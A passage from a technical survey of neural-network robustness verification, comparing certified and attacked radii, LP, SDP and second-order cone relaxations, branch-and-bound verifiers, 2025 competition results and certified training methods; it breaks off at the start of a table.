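Chen and colleagues compared certified radii with exact ones. If a point's exact radius is unknown, it still lies between the certified radius and the attacked radius, which is the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. With these radii, the true fraction at every ε can be bounded between the share of points with a certified radius of at least ε and the share with an attacked radius above ε.

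Both radii can be inaccurate. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius averaged, over 100 images, less than half the exact one. For attacked radii, *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) describes a verifier-based search for counterexamples closer than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to find the smallest successful change. The search reduced the radius in 85.2% of cases, by a median of 6% and at most 14%. The attack's error was much smaller than the verifier's, though the figures come from separate experiments.

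One can also measure the slack in the bound, which is the exact smallest margin minus the verifier's lower bound on it. Measuring slack reveals improvements too small to change any certificate, but it requires an exact solver and therefore a small model. The result may not hold for larger models, because Tjeng and colleagues found that the difference between certified and exact radii increased with depth.

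The number of certificates lost to a given slack depends on the margins, as in the max(x, y) example. Maleki and colleagues compared a loose and a tight version of SDP on an image of an 8. For every wrong label, the tight version raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.17 to 0.40. For eight of the nine labels this made no difference, because the loose bound was already positive. For the label 2, the bound rose from −0.04 to 0.18, so only the tight version certified the image.

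### Making the verifier tighter

A certified fraction that stops rising as the verifier gets tighter has not necessarily reached the true fraction, as Maleki and colleagues' results show. They tested three versions of SDP on Grad-NN. The loosest omits three constraints, including the requirements that a ReLU's output be at least zero and at least its input. The middle version restores the requirement that the output be at least zero, and the tightest has all three constraints.

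| ε | Loosest SDP | Middle SDP | Tightest SDP | LP and tightest SDP together | Not refuted by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 66% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 22% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

The certified fraction levels off between the middle and tightest versions at every ε. At ε = 0.15 it has reached the truth, as the attack confirms. At ε = 0.25 it is at least 14 points too low, since the cascade certifies 36%. (The paper's introduction puts the upper bound for this case at 48%, but the attack results it lists give 42%.)

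Versions of one method often fail on the same inputs, so when the certified fraction stops rising, the cause may be the method's limits rather than the model's. Trying a different kind of verifier is a better check than adding constraints to the same one. Only an attack or a complete verifier can show that none of the remaining inputs can be certified.

On LP-NN, the other network in the paper, the cascade and the attack both give 88% for ε = 0.1 and 78% for ε = 0.25. The 88% is less certain because it relies on SDP results that look like a copying error. The paper lists identical SDP results for both networks, with running times that match to a hundredth of a minute. The 78% depends only on the LP verifier and the attack.

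## How large is the gap on neural networks, and how much does more computation remove?

Solving the triangle relaxation exactly requires linear programs for every neuron, so fast verifiers only approximate the solution. Salman, Yang and colleagues solved it exactly in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) to measure how much of the gap came from this approximation, and found that most of the gap remained. Later verifiers have closed much of it on small networks by relating neurons to one another or by splitting the problem into cases, though some need minutes or hours per input.

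### The best result from treating neurons separately

Salman and colleagues first proved that many verifiers share a limit. Zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods enclose each ReLU's graph in a convex set independently of the other neurons. The triangle is the smallest such set, so none of these methods can prove a better bound on the margin than the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible bounds on every ReLU's input. They also showed that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve a dual problem, which search over lower bounds on the margin instead of over inputs.

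Computing the limit required solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for each end of its input range, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The table shows their MNIST results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, converted from error rates into fractions. "Greedy LP" is a fast method by Wong and Kolter that chooses the linear bounds by a fixed rule. The true fraction comes from Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier, and is given as a range where the verifier reached its one-hour time limit on some images. The adversarially trained networks were trained on images altered by PGD, and the certifiably trained ones were trained to do well on Wong and Kolter's bound. Both groups have a separate network for each ε.

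| Training | ε | Greedy LP | Exact LP | True fraction | Not refuted by PGD | Gap of exact LP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52–89.84% | 89.94% | 12.93–16.25 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 79.63% | 17.03–45.27 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96–46.63% | 46.63% | 3.91–44.58 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22–95.82% | 95.83% | 4.26–5.86 |
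| Adversarial | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62–93.89% | 93.94% | 11.91–17.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 84.14% | 27.22–45.34 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% | 2.79 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 58.33% | 62.50% | 63.67% | 66.15% | 1.17 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 42.71% | 0.32 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 12.11% | 16.38% | 16.83% | 18.15% | 0.45 |

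On the normally trained network, the exact solution closed 35% of the distance between the greedy certified fraction and the PGD bound at ε = 0.02, but only 3% at ε = 0.05. On the adversarially trained networks it closed between 18% and 36%.

PGD's failure to find some adversarial examples explains only part of the remaining gap. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier raised the share of images certified by 27 percentage points over the triangle relaxation, but left another 18% of the images undecided.

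The certifiably trained networks had a much smaller gap of 0.3 to 2.8 points. At ε = 0.3, most of the remaining distance to the PGD bound came from counterexamples that PGD had missed.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii, using ten images from each dataset and including convolutional networks. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the radius at which PGD succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for every kind of training.

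### Constraints on several neurons at once

Adding constraints that involve more than one ReLU is one way past the limit, as Singh and colleagues' network from earlier shows. Its first layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The two triangles only guarantee that a + b is at most x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3.

The sum a + b is never more than x₁ + 1. Depending on which of the two ReLUs are active, the sum is 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 1 when the inputs are between −1 and 1. Adding this one constraint lowers the upper bound on a + b from 3 to 2, the true maximum of the sum.

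The difficulty is choosing the constraints. Among 1,000 unstable ReLUs there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. A constraint on k ReLUs must also hold for up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states, so verifiers have to use small groups and select them carefully.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much such constraints help. It compares β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases, with BICCOS, which also infers extra constraints from the cases it has examined. With 150 seconds per image, the extra constraints raised the certified fraction by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of 14 networks. They may help more on box-shaped regions, because the test used round ones, where both tools lose a lot of precision for a different reason.

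### Semidefinite and second-order cone relaxations

Another way to relate neurons is to reason about their products. Three conditions describe a ReLU with input v and output z exactly: z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. The third multiplies variables, which a linear program can't handle.

Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP verifier takes the number 1, all the inputs and all the neurons, and represents the product of every pair as a new variable in a matrix P. If the entries are true products, P is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w, and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the verifier drops it and keeps the requirement that P be positive semidefinite.

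The semidefinite condition constrains all the neurons together, so it rules out many combinations of values that a separate triangle for each neuron allows. The true maximum of max(x, y) on the unit square is 1. The SDP's upper bound is (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21, and the triangle relaxation's is 1.5.

The matrix is the main computational burden. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons needs a matrix with 1,285 rows and columns, or about 1.65 million entries. The time a standard solver takes per step grows with the cube of the number of rows.

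Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only a few of the products. For two quantities whose squares are s and t and whose product is q, they require

q² ≤ s·t.

This is the semidefinite condition for a 2 × 2 matrix. It is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on the whole matrix. Four linear inequalities also bound each product using the ranges of its factors.

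The standard setting keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer, but the MNIST network above has 392,000 products just from pairing an input with a hidden neuron. The verifier selects which products to keep separately for each image and wrong label, prioritising unstable ReLUs with a wide input range and a strong influence on the margin. Leaving out a product is always sound because it only removes a constraint.

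Adding constraints can also tighten the SDP. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) describe each ReLU by two numbers, z and z − v, that are never negative. The product of any two such numbers in the network therefore can't be negative either, but the standard SDP doesn't enforce this for every product. Adding that requirement gives what they call a doubly non-negative relaxation.

One study compared a new method's bounds with exact ones on 100 random networks for each of several designs. On the basic design, with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, the new bound matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. As the networks became wider or deeper, the bounds from the standard semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation got steadily looser, while the new method's bounds stayed within 0.0001 of the exact minimum in most cases.

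These networks had random weights and only two inputs, and Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether the relaxation remains this tight on larger, trained networks. Solving the relaxation directly also takes a lot of computation, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Their faster method replaces the matrix with the product of two much thinner ones, but it can stop at a local minimum. If the value there is higher than the relaxation's true minimum, it is not a valid bound. They therefore check each answer with a second computation, which for now involves an optimisation problem as large as the original.

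### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound accepts a loose relaxation and removes its error by splitting the problem into cases. The most successful verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The contest report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, includes a description by its developers. In outline, it works as follows:

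1. Search for a counterexample with an attack, and stop if there is one.
2. Compute linear bounds on the margin, using gradient ascent to adjust their slopes. If the lower bound is positive, certify the input.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in both, so it no longer adds any error.
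4. Compute bounds for both subproblems, discard those with a positive margin, and split the others again.
5. Certify the input when no subproblems are left. If time or memory runs out first, the input stays undecided.

In the toy network from the start, at ε = 0.3, x₁ runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. The true margin is at least 0.2, but linear bounds could only prove that it is at least −0.05. The only unstable ReLU computes label B's score, max(0, x₁ − x₂). If its input is at least zero, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If its input is at most zero, B scores 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Both lower bounds are positive, so splitting this one ReLU into two cases certifies the input.

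The bound of 0.3 in the second case is looser than necessary because it comes from the point (0.2, 0.1), where x₁ − x₂ is positive and which therefore lies outside the case. β-CROWN, the part of the verifier that handles splits, tightens the bound by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin for some β ≥ 0. This term is never positive within the case, so the minimum of the sum over the whole region is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the sum is 2x₁, and the bound rises to 0.4, the exact minimum for this case. The verifier searches for the best β the same way it adjusts the slopes.

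Each round of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so 30 rounds could produce over a billion. α,β-CROWN uses GPUs to work on many subproblems in parallel, but it can still run out of time or memory on a difficult input. It can also split the input ranges, which suits networks with few inputs, and use mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

### Certified fractions and times in 2026

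The next table compares verifiers on the same model and region. The results for Grad-NN, which Raghunathan and colleagues trained to have a small bound on its slope, are from Maleki and colleagues. The other results are from Chiu and colleagues, who allow any change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) is at most a radius ρ. A Euclidean radius isn't comparable with an l-infinity ε.

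| Model and region | Verifier | Certified | Not refuted by PGD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | LP | 12.3% | 90.0% | not reported |
| | Second-order cone | 52.3% | 90.0% | 19 seconds |
| | SDP | 86.2% | 90.0% | 5.5 hours |
| | LP, second-order cone and SDP in turn | 86.2% | 90.0% | 45 minutes |
| Normally trained, MNIST, ρ = 0.15 | α-CROWN | 3.0% | 98.0% | 2 seconds |
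| | β-CROWN | 29.5% | 98.0% | 109 seconds |
| | SDP-CROWN | 42.0% | 98.0% | 8 seconds |
| | Affine-image | 69.0% | 98.0% | 10 seconds |
| | Affine-image with splitting | 86.5% | 98.0% | 27 seconds |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10, ρ = 32/255 | α-CROWN | 0.5% | 63.5% | 3 seconds |
| | β-CROWN | 12.5% | 63.5% | 122 seconds |
| | SDP-CROWN | 9.0% | 63.5% | 8 seconds |
| | Affine-image | 39.5% | 63.5% | 25 seconds |
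| | Affine-image with splitting | 49.0% | 63.5% | 49 seconds |

On Grad-NN, the second-order cone verifier closed about half the distance between LP and the attack's upper bound in 19 seconds per image. SDP closed most of the rest but took about a thousand times as long. The cascade in the fourth row works like the earlier LP and SDP cascade, but treats each wrong label separately. It certified the same fraction as SDP in about a seventh of the time.

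The LP figure for Grad-NN varies a lot between papers. At the same ε, Raghunathan and colleagues reported 3%, the earlier cascade paper by Maleki, Adibi and colleagues reported 42%, and the new paper reports 12%. The SDP figures are much closer together, at 80%, 88% and 86%. Different test images, retraining, or a different way of computing the bounds on the ReLUs' inputs could account for some of the variation. Whatever the cause, the 12% is a poor guide to how much the new verifier would improve on LP elsewhere.

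On a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, Maleki and colleagues' second-order cone verifier certified 60% of the images at ε = 0.1, while LP certified none even at 0.04. The 60% is surprisingly high, because PGD attacks on Salman and colleagues' normally trained network, which also had two hidden layers, succeeded on 53% of the images at ε = 0.05. The networks are different, so both figures could be correct, but an attack on Maleki and colleagues' network at ε = 0.1 would be a useful check.

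They also compared their second-order cone verifier with α,β-CROWN on certifiably trained convolutional networks, and the shares of images the two certified never differed by more than about three percentage points. On MNIST networks trained and tested at ε = 0.1, their verifier certified between 69.7% and 94.7% of the images, at most 2.7 points below the PGD bound. It averaged 43 seconds per image across the MNIST tests, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN, and about 305 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 120.

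It often certified slightly more than α,β-CROWN, even though α,β-CROWN is complete. Maleki and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a GPU with 12 GB of memory and stopped it after 120 seconds per property or 10,000 subproblems. Their comparison therefore shows what each tool can do with limited resources, and a larger GPU could change which tool certifies more.

The gap could be far larger when ε was larger in testing than in training. On two of the networks trained at ε = 0.1 and tested at ε = 0.15, the second-order cone verifier certified only 8.0% and 7.3% of the images, while PGD found no adversarial example for 32.0% and 34.3%. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on both networks.

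### Round regions

Chiu and colleagues' results show how much a verifier can lose by describing the input region too loosely. The points within a Euclidean distance ρ of an image form a ball, and in n dimensions the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, √n is 28.

A layer's weights turn the ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. α-CROWN bounds each neuron's input separately, which amounts to putting a box around the ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN, an earlier method, adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This added ellipsoid fits poorly when the true one is narrow and tilted.

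The new method also keeps the tilted ellipsoid itself, described as the weight matrix applied to a ball. Using this description exactly would require a large semidefinite condition. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that takes less computation to check and implies the original, so the bounds remain sound.

On the normally trained MNIST network, β-CROWN spent an average of 109 seconds per image and raised the share of images certified from α-CROWN's 3% to 29.5%. The new method reached 69% in 10 seconds without any splitting. Splitting from these tighter bounds raised the share much faster, adding another 17.5 points in about 17 seconds. The difference was even larger on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ρ = 0.25, where β-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images in 147 seconds each and the new method with splitting certified 96.5% in 7 seconds, with an upper bound of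 98.5%.

The new method with splitting left a gap of 2 to 14.5 points to the PGD bound on the five networks that weren't trained to have a small slope, including the three mentioned here. The gap was at most 2 points on nine other networks that were trained that way.

### Changes to a few pixels

In another kind of region, an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check separately. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses branch-and-bound on the choice of pixels.

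Each subproblem consists of a set of pixels S and a number l, and covers every change in which at least l of the altered pixels are in S. To bound the margin, the verifier adds up the worst effects that linear bounds allow, first for the l most harmful pixels in S and then for the most harmful of all the remaining pixels, until it has used up the attacker's budget.

If the bound isn't positive, the verifier splits the subproblem in one of two ways. It can replace S with smaller sets so that every group of l pixels from S appears in at least one of them. For instance, every pair of pixels from {1, 3, 7, 8} appears in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}. When S has only l pixels left, the verifier can instead add one more pixel to S and raise l by one, creating a subproblem for each possible choice. Once it has fixed all the pixels the attacker may change, it passes any unresolved cases to an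 exact mixed-integer solver.

Deng and colleagues' tool certified 2,799 of 3,189 candidates, or 88%, across 13 networks. The candidates exclude images with a known counterexample, but a certified fraction has to count those images too. The table includes them for the eleven MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested with every budget on 100 images each.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Certified, of 1,100 | Not refuted, of 1,100 | Gap at most |
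|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 0 points |
| 4 | 839 | 849 | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 641 | 740 | 9.0 points |
| 6 | 367 | 646 | 25.4 points |

With three pixels, the verifier and the attack together determined whether each image was robust. Each extra pixel made the remaining images much harder to certify, and the possible gap grew faster than the number of successful attacks.

With five pixels, the best earlier tool certified 375 of the images and FocusBranch certified 641, so the earlier tool's gap was at least 24 percentage points.

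At five pixels, FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds per certified image on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four H100 GPUs. These averages exclude the images it failed to certify, some of which took the full 30 minutes allowed.

### Solved and unsolved cases in the 2025 contest

The annual verification contest covers a wider range of networks. The next table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues. An instance is one network with one property to check, and it counts as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest.

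| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular track** | | | | |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 100 | 29 | 35.5% |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 180 | 22 | 131 | 15.0% |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 137 | 38 | 12.5% |
| MetaRoom (camera movements) | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Twelve other benchmarks | 2,019 | 1,140 | 879 | 0% |
| **Extended track** | | | | |
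| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 37.5% |
| ReluSplitter | 220 | 151 | 20 | 22.3% |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 61 | 0 | 15.3% |
| Power-grid control | 69 | 58 | 5 | 8.7% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 4.4% |
| Four other benchmarks | 143 | 96 | 47 | 0% |

α,β-CROWN solved 95.4% of the regular track and 80.9% of the extended track. On each benchmark, the unsolved share is an upper limit on the gap.

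Another tool, NNV, reported more proofs on CIFAR-100 (190 out of 200), but for large networks it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in other tools' counterexamples, 19 of NNV's 190 proofs counted as wrong.

The overall percentages are a poor guide to deployed models, partly because the organisers and participants don't pick the instances at random. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team made the benchmarks harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed the images that PGD could attack. The unsolved shares are therefore likely to be higher on these benchmarks than on a full test set. In Ladner and colleagues' run on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a different network and a longer time limit, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 6.58% of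 the images.

Other benchmarks make the total look better. The sentence-classification benchmark has 1,080 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080. Its networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They classify vectors that a much larger language model has already computed, and the contest doesn't verify that model. Two more of the fully solved benchmarks are synthetic. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, and the other consists of networks with planted counterexamples.

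The time limits also favour small networks and small regions. The instances in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total. The vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas ViT-Base, a common full-sized version, has about 86 million. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. One benchmark does use VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. But some of those instances allow changes to only a single pixel, so we can't judge their difficulty from the network's size alone.

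ReluSplitter shows that the gap also depends on how a network represents its function. It rewrites networks from earlier contest instances so that they have more unstable ReLUs but compute exactly the same outputs. The true answer to each instance stays the same, but the rewritten versions are harder to verify. The resulting benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and α,β-CROWN left 22.3% of it unsolved.

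## Why is the gap smaller for models trained to be certified, and what does that cost?

ReluSplitter showed that two networks with identical outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. Certified training uses this by training a network on the bounds that a verifier will later compute, much as Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on the sum of worst leaves. The resulting networks usually have a small gap, but they mislabel more unaltered inputs.

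### Training on the bound

Training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss for one input is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong label i, and the sum runs over all wrong labels. Interval training replaces each mᵢ with its interval lower bound over the region. The loss rises whenever an mᵢ falls, so this version is at least as high as the loss at any input in the region. Adversarial training instead computes the loss at a point found by an attack such as PGD, so its loss is at most the worst one.

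In the toy network with ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.8 at the test point, its true minimum is 0.6, and the interval bound is 0.4. The corresponding losses are 0.37, 0.44 and 0.51. The last loss depends only on the interval bound, so training can lower it either by raising the true minimum, which makes the network more robust, or by bringing the bound closer to the true minimum, which makes the network easier to check.

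Gowal and colleagues showed that interval bounds, though very loose on ordinary networks, can become tight if training is set up carefully. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the schedule. Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile, they minimised

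κ · (loss on the unaltered input) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss),

lowering κ from 1 to 0. Later changes to the initial weights and the regularisation made shorter schedules possible. Interval training is also fast, whereas training on linear relaxations can take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019).

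On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues' network had a robust error of 6.12% under attack and a certified robust error of 8.05%, so the gap was at most 1.9 points. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) instead trained for sparse weights and stable ReLUs, both of which speed up exact verification. Their network had a robust error of 7.95% under attack and a certified robust error of 19.32%, so the gap was at most 11.4 points.

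Both results are now out of date. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods in a single codebase with careful tuning, and plain interval training reached 5.70% error under attack and 6.20% certified error.

### When interval bounds are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study what happens to the weights. They start with networks that have no ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and an input box of radius ε in every feature, the radii of the output ranges are

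- exact: |W₂W₁|ε
- by intervals: |W₂||W₁|ε

where ε stands for a vector with that number in every entry. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The interval formula removes the signs first. Tightness is the exact radius divided by the interval radius, so a tightness of 1 means that the interval bound is exact.

When the earlier layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is applied twice, x₂ cancels out of the first output. Intervals don't account for this cancellation, so they give twice the true radius, and the tightness is 1/2.

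The bounds are exact for every box if and only if such cancellation never happens. This means that, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them that contribute must have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights, one on each side of the hidden layer. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but some other weights do too.

The condition is still very restrictive. The signs of the entries in the product W₂W₁ determine whether each output rises or falls with each input. If every weight is nonzero, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. With two inputs and two outputs, such a network couldn't even compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

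Before training, when the weights are random, the tightness of the bounds for a network with n hidden neurons is about √(π/(2n)). For n = 500 this is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and for six layers of this width it is below 0.0002. This probably helps explain why training has to begin with a small ε.

Mao and colleagues then prove, under some technical conditions, that a small gradient step to reduce the extra loss caused by ε can't reduce the tightness. For ReLU networks, they rely on measurements around individual inputs. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, the tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.80 after interval training. With ε = 8/255, the values were 0.007 and 0.98.

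Interval training also leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. CTBENCH (Mao and colleagues) counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive across 50 randomly altered copies of each image. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many as EDAC, a strong adversarial training method. Sampling can miss some unstable ReLUs, but for the certifiably trained networks the count was close to the upper bound from interval analysis.

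### What tight bounds cost

With ε = 2/255, the four-layer CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 81.2% after adversarial training and 63.0% after interval training. With ε = 8/255, it was 69.3% and 42.2%, respectively. Interval-certifiable networks can in theory approximate any continuous function, but training hasn't produced any that avoid this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

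The restriction on signs is one likely cause. Another is that training can make a ReLU stable by keeping it inactive over the whole region. The bound on that ReLU is then exact, but the ReLU contributes nothing to the scores. Inactive ReLUs can't be the full explanation, because in CTBENCH, on MNIST with ε = 0.1, two newer methods left fewer ReLUs active than plain interval training did, and both were more accurate.

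The network's depth and width matter too. Extra depth reduces the bounds' initial tightness much faster than extra width does, so training has to compensate more for depth. When Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers on interval bounds, the certified fraction of the training set peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network kept raising that fraction, with diminishing gains. On the test set with ε = 2/255, doubling the width raised the certified fraction by 0.3 to 1.2 points for three training methods. With ε = 8/255, it raised the certified fraction for one method and slightly lowered it for plain interval training.

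### Why looser bounds often train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds, though better for verification, can be worse for training. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it, at ε = 0.3. The precision score in the table is the area under the curve of certified fraction against ε, measured on a normally trained network.

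| Bounds | Precision score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and keeps exact linear formulas everywhere else. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final margin.

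hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals on every network. Any input that intervals certify, hBox certifies too, so the best possible network for hBox must have at least as high a certified fraction as the best one for intervals. The lower result therefore means that gradient descent found worse weights.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter losses. The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for every w. For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the flat lower line and gets the exact bound of 1. For w just above 0, it switches to the sloped line and the bound drops to w, which is nearly 0. The gradient to the left of this jump is zero, so gradient descent can't account for the jump. The interval bound has no jump because it is 1 for every w.

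The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. The slope u/(u − l) of a zonotope's lines is a ratio of two quantities that depend on earlier weights, and later layers combine these ratios. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, the bounds in a network with three layers of 100 neurons can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, while interval bounds remain piecewise linear. This degree is a worst-case limit and doesn't show how badly behaved a typical loss is.

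The table fits this explanation, since only intervals have both good properties, but five methods are not much evidence. A more direct test worsened the interval bounds. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω at each end. Another widened each end by at most ω, so its bounds were tighter, but the amount jumped as the weights changed, which made them discontinuous. With ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of the images, while the discontinuous version certified 57.0% with the most jumps and 81.8% with just a few. With ω = 0.01, even the largest number of jumps did no harm. So discontinuity can make training much less effective, but the damage depends on the number and size of the jumps, and some discontinuity can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

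Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter methods, but removing one flaw often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. Tighter methods do sometimes beat intervals, though. On a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for intervals. Training that starts with CROWN-IBP (R) and gradually switches to intervals can also beat intervals alone.

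### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods combine the adversarial loss with the interval loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives the formulas for several of them. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (interval loss).

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. In the toy network, α = 0.25 gives a loss of about 0.46, between the true worst-case loss of 0.44 and the interval loss of 0.51.

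SABR also starts with an attack, but then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point the attack finds. The box has radius τε, where τ is a fraction chosen in advance.

Either loss can be lower than the true worst case, so neither would be sound as a certificate. This doesn't make the certified results unsound, because a separate sound verifier checks the finished network.

Mixed losses penalize loose bounds less than interval training does. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.18 for SABR and 0.80 for interval training. SABR also had higher clean accuracy (75.6% compared with 63.0%) and a higher certified fraction (57.7% compared with 51.3%). A complete verifier therefore doesn't need very tight interval bounds at this ε. With ε = 8/255, SABR's tightness was 0.95, and the certified fractions were almost equal,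 at 31.2% and 31.0%.

The looser networks need a stronger verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published versions of these methods for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 and checked the resulting networks with CROWN alone. It certified 53.2% of the images for interval training, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. CTBENCH used a complete verifier on its own versions, and interval training came last instead of first, with 56.0%, compared with 63.6% for SABR and 64.4% for MTL-IBP.

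### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Two methods from 2026 use a teacher, an adversarially trained network, to help train the network that will be certified. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the new network to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered images. De Palma's CC-Dist instead matches the two networks' values in the last hidden layer. Both methods also use interval bounds in training.

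The next table puts them beside the CTBENCH results. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs. The gap is in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | Not refuted by attacks | Certified | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
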